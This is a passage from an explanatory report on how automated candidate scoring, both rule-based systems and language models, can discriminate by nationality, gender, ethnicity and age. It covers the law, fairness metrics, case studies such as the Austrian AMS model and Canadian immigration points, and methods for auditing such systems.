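# Bias by nationality, gender, ethnicity and age in the automated scoring of candidates, and how to audit it

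## What candidate scoring is and what counts as discrimination

Candidate scoring turns applications into numbers, ranks or yes/no answers so that an organisation can choose among more people than it can take. Employers score applicants for jobs, universities for courses, and some governments for visas. The scoring system is the whole procedure that leads to the result, including the software, the instructions given to it, the rules around it and the cut-off above which an application moves forward.

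Scores can differ between men and women, or between ethnic groups, for reasons that range from lawful to clearly illegal. Telling these reasons apart requires some law and basic arithmetic, because legal systems distinguish several ways a trait can influence a decision, and "fair" has several precise meanings that conflict with one another.

### From application to decision

A typical hiring process first filters out applications that lack a requirement, such as a licence or permission to work. It then scores and ranks the rest, and the top candidates form a shortlist. A person interviews them and makes the decision. Some organisations merge or skip stages. For example, a visa scheme may admit everyone above a fixed score, and a recruiter with twenty applications may never rank them. A gap between groups can arise at any stage, and candidates rejected by the filter never reach the interviewer,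 who might have noticed a mistake.

The scorer may be a set of fixed rules that people write in advance, such as five points for a degree and ten for three years' experience. Anyone can recompute the total by hand. The scorer may also be a statistical model. In that case, a developer supplies past applications and their outcomes, such as who got an interview or a good appraisal, and an algorithm finds the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. If past recruiters preferred men, the model reproduces that preference too.

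A large language model (LLM), software trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, can score candidates without any record of the employer's past decisions. Someone writes an instruction, adds the vacancy and the application, and the model generates an answer. That answer can take several forms, all of which count as scoring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told models to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, had models score each résumé against a job description. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked for an estimated salary, a ranked list of ten suitable jobs and a short written rationale for each candidate.

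### The four protected attributes

The law restricts decisions based on certain traits, called protected attributes. There are many, including religion and disability, but this report covers gender, ethnicity, age and nationality.

Most statutes cover gender under the word "sex", and most tests of scoring systems compare only men with women. Ethnicity includes race, colour and ancestry. US federal law protects people aged 40 or older from age discrimination, while EU and UK law protect people of every age.

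Nationality needs more care because it can mean either citizenship, a legal tie to a state, or national origin, which is where a person or their ancestors come from. An employer normally has to check that a new hire may lawfully work in the country. Citizens meet this requirement, but permanent residents and recognised refugees can also meet it. The employer may therefore screen every candidate for permission to work. Rejecting all non-citizens goes further than the check requires and is lawful only in special cases, such as some security posts. A score that drops because of a Vietnamese surname or a Nigerian birthplace is responding to signs of national origin, which have nothing to do with permission to work.

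Legal systems differ in how far they prohibit discrimination by nationality. The main US employment discrimination statute covers national origin but not citizenship as such, which a separate immigration statute partly protects. UK law treats nationality as part of race. EU rules on racial equality do not cover nationality, but free movement law forbids employers to treat workers from other member states worse because of their nationality.

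Employers may openly use age more often than nationality, gender or ethnicity. Some age rules are meant to protect people, such as minimum ages for dangerous work. US federal law allows an employer to reject a 25-year-old as too young, though some states prohibit it. In the EU and the UK, the employer would need to justify the rejection. A maximum recruitment age, for instance, may be lawful if it secures a reasonable period of service after costly training. Different statutes govern how governments select immigrants, and Australia and Canada both openly award more points to younger adults.

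### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a candidate worse because of a protected attribute. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) cites a 2019 US case against a retail chain in which staff at two stores had allegedly told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. An employer can discriminate directly without hostility. If it marks women down because it believes, even correctly, that women on average leave sooner, it still treats an individual worse because of her sex. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and US law forbids it just as it forbids discrimination from dislike (Kline et al., 2022). US courts do look for intent, but they can infer it from the difference in treatment.

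Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In 2019, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a trucking company, alleging that its physical abilities test screened out women disproportionately. A scoring rule that awards points for unbroken employment could have a similar effect, since more women than men interrupt their careers to care for children.

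An employer can defend such a rule, and the defence is where the three legal systems differ most in wording.

| | Name for direct / indirect discrimination | What justifies a neutral rule with unequal effects | When direct use of the attribute is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Disparate treatment / disparate impact | The rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity; for age, a reasonable factor other than age is enough | Narrowly, where sex, national origin or age is a genuine qualification for the job; never race |
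| EU | Direct / indirect discrimination | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means | Genuine occupational requirement; for age, also a proportionate means to a legitimate aim |
| UK | Direct / indirect discrimination | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Occupational requirement; for age, also a proportionate means to a legitimate aim |

In a US disparate impact case, as Yu and colleagues describe the sequence, the claimants first show a difference in outcomes between groups, often with a rule of thumb such as the four-fifths rule. The employer may then show that the difference comes from criteria the job requires. The case therefore depends on how an attribute such as gender or ethnicity affects the score, not on the size of the gap alone. The attribute may affect the score through job-related factors, which bear on how well the candidate would do the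 work, or through proxies, such as a name or an address, which carry information about the attribute and can stand in for it.

### Four meanings of a fair score

Auditors need conditions they can measure, and four come up often. The one closest to the idea of direct discrimination is that the result should stay the same when only the candidate's identity changes. For example, a résumé's score should not change if the only edit is replacing the name Emily with Lakisha.

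A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who pass a stage. The condition of equal selection rates requires this share to be the same for every group, regardless of how qualified the candidates are.

The other two conditions also depend on an outcome, such as whether the candidate would do the job well. Error rates are equal if the scorer wrongly rejects the same share of capable candidates in each group and wrongly passes the same share of candidates who are not capable. A score has equal meaning if candidates who receive it are equally likely to do well, whichever group they belong to. For example, if 70 out of 100 men with a score of 8 do well, so do 70 out of 100 women with that score.

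Equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal meaning generally cannot all hold when the groups differ in the measured outcome, though each seems like something a fair system should have. In this invented example, 100 people apply from each of two groups, and by the employer's measure 50 in group A would do well but only 20 in group B. The scorer passes 40 of the 50 capable candidates in group A and 10 of the other 50. The remaining columns show group B under three cut-offs, each matching group A on one condition.

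| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal selection rate | Group B, equal meaning of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would do well, out of 100 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pass | 50 | 32 | 50 | 15 |
| Pass and would do well | 40 | 16 | 18 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 50% | 15% |
| Capable candidates rejected | 20% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Other candidates passed | 20% | 20% | 40% | 4% |
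| Passes who would do well | 80% | 50% | 36% | 80% |

Whichever cut-off the employer picks for group B, two of the three conditions fail. A cleverer cut-off would not rescue them. Let *p* be the share of a group who would do well, *t* the share of those people who pass, *s* the group's selection rate and *v* the share of its passes who would do well. The part of the group that both passes and would do well is *p* × *t*. Counted from the other end, it is *s* × *v*. Therefore

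*t* = *s* × *v* / *p*

If two groups have the same *s* and *v* but a different *p*, their *t* must differ, so capable candidates in one group are more likely to be rejected than those in the other. The only exception is the useless case in which no capable candidate passes.

Better prediction does not remove the conflict either. A perfect scorer makes no errors and everyone it passes does well, but it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B because those are the shares who would do well. A lottery gives both groups the same selection and error rates, but the candidates it passes have a 50% chance of success in group A and a 20% chance in group B.

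The argument relies on the questionable assumption that the measured outcome is accurate. "Would do well" usually means something like a manager's rating. If managers underrate people in group B, the true number may be well above 20, and part of the conflict comes from the measurement. Employers also rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed, so error rates often depend on estimates.

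A scoring system that never receives names or any other trace of identity, and applies one cut-off to everybody, could fully meet the condition that only identity changes and still produce selection rates of 50% and 32%. No legal system in the table above adopts any of the four conditions in full. Unequal selection rates can give rise to an indirect discrimination claim but do not decide it. Setting a separate cut-off for each group, as the invented example does, would usually be direct discrimination.

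### What field experiments found about human recruiters

A gap between groups in a scoring system's results is easier to interpret when compared with the gap that human recruiters produce. The best evidence on human recruiters comes from matched application tests, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in an identity cue, such as a name that signals ethnicity, and count the replies.

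Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 study, which became a model for later ones, used fictitious résumés to apply for jobs advertised in Boston and Chicago. According to Gao and colleagues, résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a difference of about 3.2 percentage points from the 6.5% callback rate for Black names.

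Kline and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale between 2019 and 2021. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level vacancies at 108 of the largest US companies. Each vacancy received up to four pairs of applications, with a distinctively white name on one application in each pair and a distinctively Black name on the other. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points is 9% of the Black contact rate. This is far below 50%, partly because these employers replied to many more applicants, so a similar gap in points is a smaller proportion. Any comparison of an LLM with "the human gap" therefore needs to specify whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the Black contact rate.

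Papers that cite the experiment also differ on the size of the gap. Keita and colleagues put it at 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues put it at 1.6, which they describe as the gap after conditioning on employer-by-occupation fixed effects, that is, among applications to the same employer for the same kind of work. None of the main tables in the original article, by Kline and colleagues, contains such an estimate. When Kline and colleagues fit firm and job-title effects together, they report a mean gap of 1.96 points. A much lower figure would be surprising, because both applications in a pair went to the same vacancy and so already shared an employer and an occupation.

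The figure for the average effect of a distinctively Black name is 2.1. The article also reports 1.6, but for other quantities. One is the race gap for a single reference type of applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree, club or pronouns on his résumé, in a model that lets the gap vary with those features. Another is the mean across firms in one modelled distribution of firm gaps.

Race gaps varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), a follow-up that named 97 of the employers, put the race gap at 24% among firms with the worst grade and 3% among firms with the best. An auditor can also find an average gap of zero when some firms discriminate against men and others against women. Men and women had almost exactly the same contact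 rate overall, but apparel stores favoured women by an estimated 6.1 percentage points and two wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by 3.4.

This baseline isn't purely human either, because 83 of the 108 firms took applications through outside platforms, which often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues doubt that the software explains why firms differ, because race gaps varied much less between platforms (a standard deviation of 0.6 points) than between firms (1.9 points). Squaring the ratio of these figures attributes about a tenth of the variance between firms to platforms; the article prints 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The experiment also stops at the first contact, so it cannot detect bias at the interview or in the final choice.

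Estimates of age discrimination differ. Kline and colleagues found a penalty of only 0.6 points for applicants over 40. Lippens and colleagues (2023) pooled nearly all the matched application tests published between 2005 and 2020 and, according to Keita and colleagues' summary, found discrimination against older candidates at least as severe as discrimination against candidates with salient ethnic characteristics. Study design may explain some of the difference. Kline and colleagues' US experiment covered only entry-level jobs at very large companies. It spread ages evenly from 22 to 58 and split them at 40, so the older group included many people in their early forties. Contact rates fell slightly but steadily with age, so a test comparing 30-year-olds with 60-year-olds would probably have found a wider gap.

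## How rule-based scores come to depend on nationality, gender, ethnicity and age

A rule-based score can come to depend on nationality, gender, ethnicity or age through any of four parts: the inputs, the points each input is worth, the cut-off, and the exceptions, which exempt some candidates from the scoring or change the weights used for them. The score is calculated the same way whether a person chose the weights or a statistical method fitted them to past results. An auditor can often find the dependence by reading the rules, before collecting any data on outcomes, whereas an LLM has no comparable list of weights to read.

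### Rules that use identity openly

The tutoring company iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Such a rule rejects applicants over the age limit regardless of their experience. It also depends on gender, since it rejects a woman of 57 but not a man of the same age.

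According to HR Dive's summary of the EEOC's complaint, iTutorGroup immediately rejected an applicant who gave her real date of birth. She reapplied about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

The UK Home Office used nationality in a similar way to sort visa applications. Its "streaming" tool took nationality as one of its inputs and put applications into a green, yellow or red lane (Statewatch, *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*). The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, brought a legal challenge, which its barristers summarise in *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020). JCWI argued that the tool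 discriminated directly on grounds of race and created a feedback loop, in which applicants with "suspect" nationalities were more likely to be refused and those refusals were then used to justify keeping their nationalities on the list of suspect nationalities.

A hypothetical example shows how such a loop can sustain itself. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 in each group do not meet the visa conditions. An ordinary check catches 50 of them and an intensive check catches all 100. If only the second country is on the list, and its applicants therefore get the intensive check, its refusal rate is 10% and the first country's is 5%. The next year, these rates seem to justify the listing, even though the same share of applicants from each country failed to meet the conditions.

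The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before any court had ruled on the claim. It told the BBC that it did not accept critics' description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people". According to Computer Weekly (2020), it promised to redesign the tool by 30 October and to consider the use of nationality as part of that work.

The Dutch foreign ministry has profiled applicants for short-stay visas since 2015. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism collective, investigated the system with the newspaper NRC and found that the profiles used variables such as nationality, gender and age. It also found that the ministry's data protection officer had warned of ethnic discrimination. "High risk" applicants went to an intensive track that could mean long delays, according to Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023).

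A government factsheet from NetherlandsWorldwide (2023) describes an imaginary applicant, Fred, who once overstayed a visa. But he also matches a profile that counts in his favour, because many people of his nationality and age group, travelling for the same purpose, have applied without problems. Someone with the same history but a different passport may match no such profile, or match one that counts against them.

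A consular officer still makes the decision, so the effect of the profiles depends on how much officers rely on them. The *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, which examined the Dutch system, recommended experiments to measure this reliance, because a correlation between the system's output and the officers' decisions could not show it. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the system as "in use" in a register entry last changed on 23 February 2026. The ministry says the inputs include profiles based on similar past applications.

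### Weights copied from past decisions

A score can put a group at a disadvantage even if nobody writes a rule against that group. From 1982 to 1986, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to screen applicants for interview. A staff member had built it from past admissions data. The school relied on it once its choices matched the selection panel's 90–95% of the time, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43*. That figure measures how closely the program copied the panel, so it would have been just as high if the panel was prejudiced. The program gave lower scores to women and to people with non-European names. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

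Two lecturers reported the program in 1986. One of them recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) that most colleagues ostracised him, and that the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of systematic racial discrimination. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* points out that Black and Asian students seemed well represented in every year, so there was little sign of the problem in the school's intake. A school can admit many minority students and still deny others an interview they would have got under another name.

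Amazon ran into the same problem with a model for rating job applicants, Reuters reported in 2018. Engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found but could not be sure it had found them all, and it abandoned the project. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

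### The Austrian employment model, worked through

Unlike St George's and Amazon, Austria's public employment service, AMS, published some of the weights of its model, which it planned to use to ration help to jobseekers. According to Bachberger-Strolz's *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, the idea arose around 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for labour market programmes.

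*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents how the model estimated each person's chance of finding work and sorted people into three bands. People were placed in the high band if they had more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work within seven months, and in the low band if they had less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within two years. Everyone else fell into the middle band, which was to get the most support.

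The short-term estimate starts from a constant of 0.10 and adds a weight for each trait. A formula then turns the total, *x*, into a chance between 0 and 1:

chance = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The two jobseekers below differ only in gender, age band and citizenship. Both completed an apprenticeship, work in services and live in a district with a good job market. Both had a job for at least three quarters of the past four years and registered as unemployed in one of those years, never for long. Neither has a health impairment or care duties, and neither has taken part in an AMS training measure.

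| | Man under 30, Austrian | Woman of 50 or over, non-EU citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Gender | 0 | −0.14 |
| Age band | 0 | −0.70 |
| Citizenship | 0 | −0.05 |
| Total | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| Estimated chance | 74% | 53% |
| Band | High | Middle |

Most of the gap comes from age. Changing only the man's gender would make his chance 71%, and changing only his citizenship would make it 73%. Moving him only to the oldest age band would lower it to 58%, below the cut-off. The positive weight for past unemployment probably reflects seasonal workers, who often return to a job quickly.

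A single weight for gender can also hide the fact that being a woman raises the score in some groups and lowers it in others. AMS later disclosed a fuller, 371-term version of the equation, in which the effect of gender varies with other traits. For young Austrians with only compulsory schooling and no past unemployment, it gives women a higher chance than men in services (53% against 49%) but a lower one in production (48% against 54%).

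The older woman's 53% moves her into the band with the most support, whereas in a hiring score it would lose her the place. The people who stood to lose were those in the low band, which outsiders could not recalculate because the documentation gives no weights for the two-year estimate. When *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) reported on the system, AMS had released only two of its 96 models.

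AMS's spokeswoman defended the model, telling the journalist Johannes Gress that the algorithm reflected the real situation on the labour market. The documentation partly supports this. Among jobseekers with complete records, the model put 39% of men and 21% of women in the high band. In that band, 80% of both the men and the women found work, so a high score meant the same for both groups in the sense used in the previous section.

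But AMS also used the description to allocate support. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter and colleagues, 2020) argues that people from groups with poor prospects would land in the low band more often, get less help and then stay unemployed, which would confirm the prediction and feed into the next version of the model. The objection seems right in principle, because predicting who will struggle is different from predicting who would benefit from help. AMS gave the low band less because, in its experience, expensive programmes hardly improved the chances of people in either the lowest or the highest band. Testing that would require evidence of what support achieves, which a model of job chances does not provide.

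Kayser-Bril reports that the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, also answered that the service spent half its resources on women and that women were underrepresented in the low band. Allhutter and colleagues note that AMS later dropped the equal funding policy. Kopf's claim about the low band conflicts with the documentation, which shows that 5% of women and 3% of men with complete records were in it, but he may have been counting other jobseekers as well.

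Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version for young adults and applied it to survey and administrative data on 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna. The model misclassified about a third of them. Among those who did not find work, the share wrongly placed in the high band was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, so young women were more likely to miss out on help they needed. The test set contained only about 200 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is still informative, because an auditor who read only the main published equation, which has a negative weight for women, would have expected the opposite error.

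The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its national launch. On 1 September 2025 a court found that the system complied with data protection law because advisers kept the final decision, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound adds that the ruling supports the tool's "continued use", but Kopf says in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that AMS had to delete the data and the model in 2020 and will not revive the project. The case concerned data protection, so the court did not rule on whether the weights for gender and citizenship were discriminatory.

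### Age points in Canada's immigration ranking

Canada openly and lawfully awards points for youth. It ranks skilled immigrants using the points table in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria* and invites those with the highest totals to apply for permanent residence. A candidate without a partner gets 110 points if aged 20 to 29 and none from the age of 45. The two single candidates below differ only in age, and neither works in one of the high-wage occupations that have earned extra points since 3 November 2026.

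| | Age 29 | Age 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 110 | 0 |
| Master's degree | 135 | 135 |
| Top marks in English | 136 | 136 |
| One year of work in Canada | 40 | 40 |
| Strong English combined with a degree and with three years' work abroad | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 521 | 411 |

On 15 October 2026, the cut-off in a round for people with Canadian work experience was 519, according to Immigration.ca. The younger candidate would have received an invitation. Excellent French would have raised the older candidate's score to 485, which was too low for that round but enough for a French-language round the next day, where the cut-off was 435. Separate rounds like this can matter more than any weight in the main table.

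Robitaille (2022), in *Express Entry*, describes the aim of the ranking as finding the immigrants with the best chance of succeeding in the Canadian labour market. Another reason to favour younger immigrants is that they have more years of work and taxes ahead of them, but the points follow this reason only loosely. Someone aged 45 gets no age points, despite having 20 years left until 65, more than half of the 36 years that a 29-year-old has. The argument from labour market success has the same weakness as the Austrian defence. If older immigrants do worse partly because employers prefer younger people, the points penalise them a second time. The table is at least public, so candidates can work out their totals and voters can object to the weights.

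### Neutral rules that do the same work

Canada's table also has lines that favour some groups without mentioning age or origin. Three years of work abroad earn as many points as twenty, so older candidates get no points for most of their experience. Employers sometimes go further and reject anyone with more than, say, seven years' experience, which amounts to an age limit of 29 for someone who starts work at 22 and works continuously.

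Penalties for career gaps tend to fall on women and can lower their scores as much as an explicit gender weight. The Austrian equation subtracts 0.14 for being a woman and 0.74 for having spent less than 75% of the past four years in work. If 30% of women and 10% of men had such a gap, women would lose an average of 0.22 and men 0.07, a difference of 0.15. Deleting the gender weight would then remove only about half of women's combined disadvantage.

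Requiring a local degree excludes most people who moved to the country as adults. The requirement correlates more closely with where people grew up than with their citizenship, since it excludes citizens who studied abroad and admits foreigners who studied locally. Place of residence can have a similar effect. The Austrian model subtracts up to 0.83 for living in a district with a weak job market, and Allhutter and colleagues warn that this could act as a proxy for belonging to an ethnic minority. Any of these rules may also have a good reason behind it, and telling proxies from job-related factors requires evidence about the work.

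### Reviewing a rulebook line by line

The invented rulebook below is for an accounting job with a cut-off of 18 points. A candidate with a local degree and five years' unbroken experience scores 20 and passes.

| Rule | Effect on that candidate | Who is more likely to lose | Question for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local degree 10 points, foreign degree 0 | With a foreign degree: 10, fails | People who grew up abroad | Would a check that the degree is equivalent do? |
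| 2 points per year of experience, up to 5 years | With 9 years: still 20 | Older candidates | Do people stop improving after five years? |
| Reject if over 10 years' experience | With 11 years: fails whatever the score | Older candidates | What harm does the rule prevent? |
| Minus 4 for a gap of over 12 months | With a gap: 16, fails | Women, carers | Do people with gaps perform worse? |
| Employee referral goes straight to interview | With a referral: no score needed | Groups with few members on the staff | Why not score these candidates too? |

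A reviewer can work through a real rulebook in this order:

1. Get the version in force, including the code, lookup lists and instructions for overrides. Recalculate a few dozen past scores by hand. If they do not match, the document is incomplete or out of date.
2. Mark every input that is a protected attribute or that the system derives from one, such as an age from a date of birth or an ethnicity from a name.
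3. For each remaining input, write down which groups are less likely to have the favourable value, and use workforce or census figures where they exist.
4. Compare each weight with the distance to the cut-off. In the example, a penalty of 4 points is decisive because the candidate had only 2 to spare. Then run pairs of invented candidates through the whole sum, changing one trait at a time and then several together.
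5. Find out what each side of a cut-off receives. In Austria, a lower score could bring more help or less, depending on the band.
6. Read the exceptions as closely as the main rules, and look for inputs that count for only one group. The Austrian model took care duties into account only for women. It also had separate versions for people with incomplete records, including migrants.
7. Ask where the weights came from. If someone fitted them to past decisions, check those decisions for bias. If the system's own results flow back into the weights, look for a loop like the one in the visa example.
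8. Have the employer write a reason for each line that disadvantages a group, with evidence and the alternatives it considered. Remove the lines for which nobody can give one, then repeat step 4, because a candidate's margin over the cut-off changes whenever a rule does.

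## How a language model's score comes to depend on identity

An auditor has to work out what influences an LLM's score by changing the input and seeing how the output changes, because the billions of numbers inside the model aren't labelled with their effects, such as "career gap, minus 4".

### From prompt to score

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It adds one of these tokens to the text and repeats the process. When prompted to score a candidate, it generates the score in the same way. A name or a pronoun enters the same calculation as a degree, and nothing in the process separates the two kinds of information.

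Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used a typical prompt in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They told the model to act as an expert in matching freelance developers with projects, gave it one profile and one project description, and asked for the probability of hiring from 0 to 10, followed by a justification of at most two sentences. Because the score comes first, the justification cannot have influenced it and may leave out what did. "Probability of hiring" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it means the model should predict what recruiters do, which could include their discrimination.

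A yes/no answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Software with access to the token probabilities can calculate a graded score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", a method that *ReGround* (2026) applies to a task outside hiring. If "yes" has a probability of 0.48 and "no" 0.32, the score is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. If a different name changes the probabilities to 0.44 and 0.36, the score falls to 0.55, but the answer is still "yes".

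*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six output formats using four models and 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected added or removed qualifications most reliably. One model gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0, and 59.5 when it lacked three required qualifications, but shortlisted both versions in every yes/no run. A yes/no test for bias could therefore miss an effect of the same size.

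Models also use the scoring scale differently. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes/no answers was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so an employer that switches models but keeps the same cut-off may change who passes.

When a prompt contains two candidates, their order affects which one the model picks. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If an employer always lists candidates alphabetically, this effect could favour groups whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet.

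### Ranking by similarity

Running an LLM on every application is expensive, so some systems first rank candidates with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes one list for the job, **a**, and one for each application, **b**, and ranks the applications by cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

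The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes this calculation as the core of modern candidate–job matching. In the two-stage design of *ConFit v3* (2026), embeddings pick the top 20 résumés and an LLM reorders them. A candidate ranked 21st by the embeddings never reaches the LLM, so even a fair LLM cannot correct that ranking.

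Identity can affect the similarity without anyone intending it. In a simplified embedding with two numbers (real ones have hundreds), the first might track engineering and the second might happen to track masculine-sounding text. If the job's embedding is (0.9, 0.3), an application at (0.9, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.99 and one at (0.9, −0.2) has 0.86, although their engineering content is identical.

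Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that in two embedding models, job ads with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" were closer to male words such as "he" and "son" than ads with words such as "collaborative" were. Kitahara and Yamaguchi did not test whether this changed how applications ranked.

### Recovering the hidden weights

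In real applications, candidates' features are correlated. Older candidates usually have more experience, for example, so a simple comparison of scores by age mixes the effects of age and experience. A factorial design avoids this by creating candidates with every combination of features. The auditor has the model score them all and fits a regression, which estimates how many points each feature adds or subtracts.

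This invented example has two features:

| | Enough experience | Too little experience |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Woman | 7.8 | 6.2 |

With *W* = 1 for a woman and *L* = 1 for too little experience, the regression gives

score = 8.0 − 0.2*W* − 2.0*L* + 0.4(*W* × *L*)

Men and women both average 7.0, so the average effect of gender is zero. The last term, called an interaction, shows that the effect depends on experience. Women lose 0.2 points among the strong candidates, where most shortlists come from, and gain 0.2 among the weak ones.

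Hoffmann and colleagues, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the platform uses. They combined 10,800 invented profiles of software developers in France with 16 project descriptions and had the model score each of the 172,800 pairs three times. The first names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man.

| Change from a candidate who matches the project | Effect on the score, out of 10 |
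|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name instead of a European man's | +0.002, not significant |
| Arabic man's name instead of a European man's | +0.001, not significant |

A weighted sum of the features accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so in this setting the LLM scored candidates roughly as if it were adding fixed points for each feature, though nobody had specified those points.

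The average effect of a name was close to zero, but the effect varied with the candidate's other characteristics. The model lowered women's scores more than men's for charging less than the client's budget and for having worked in a different industry. It lowered them less for charging more than the budget, for lacking experience and for having only a bachelor's degree. An Arabic-named man who matched the project perfectly scored 0.026 points below his European counterpart, while one with too little experience scored about 0.045 above. Hoffmann and colleagues describe these as fundamentally different evaluation criteria. That seems too strong, because the differences were a few hundredths of a point and scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. Differences this small matter mainly between candidates who are nearly tied.

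Rankings have to separate such candidates. In a test outside hiring, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that separate scoring left 60% of pairs tied, while direct comparison left only 4% tied. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank three profiles at a time, names influenced the results more than they did in individual scoring. Their appendix prints the scoring prompt in place of the ranking prompt, so others cannot repeat the ranking test exactly.

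The weights also changed with the job. Among writers of search-engine content, a field on Malt with far more women than software development, the model gave women significantly lower scores on average. Finding no bias in one occupation is therefore weak evidence that the same model is unbiased in another.

### What training contributes

Developers first train an LLM to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then makes it follow instructions and behave as the developer wants. Either phase could make the model's scores depend on identity, but the evidence is much better for post-training.

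*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied the first phase in OLMo 7B, whose developer published its training text. In a sample of that text, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's writing about these occupations followed the same pattern and mentioned women even less. This is a correlation, because the study did not retrain the model on balanced text. Writing "he" about engineers is also different from giving a female engineer a lower score, so the link from training text to hiring scores is plausible but still conjecture.

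Post-training is easier to test, because researchers can give the same hiring task to the versions of a model from before and after it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten such pairs of models on jobs in 177 occupations. Each model chose between two résumés that stated the candidate's gender and race. Post-training made the advantage of women over men, and of Black over white candidates, about five times as large.

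The weights on qualifications also grew, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their former size. The base models had chosen almost at random, and most of the increase in the weight on identity came from models starting to respond to the résumé at all. Relative to the weight on qualifications, it grew only about 10% to 50%. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found smaller effects in the same direction for gender and race. Post-trained models were 1.1–1.5% more likely than their base versions to call back women and Black applicants. Most post-trained models also shifted against older applicants.

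Nobody knows which part of post-training does this. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. The margins of error for these three estimates overlap widely, so only the increase from the base model is well established, and part of it may come from the different prompt that the base model needed. The text used in the first stage does not explain the increase, because it had only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated the tested occupations with men.

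### Identity that the application does not state

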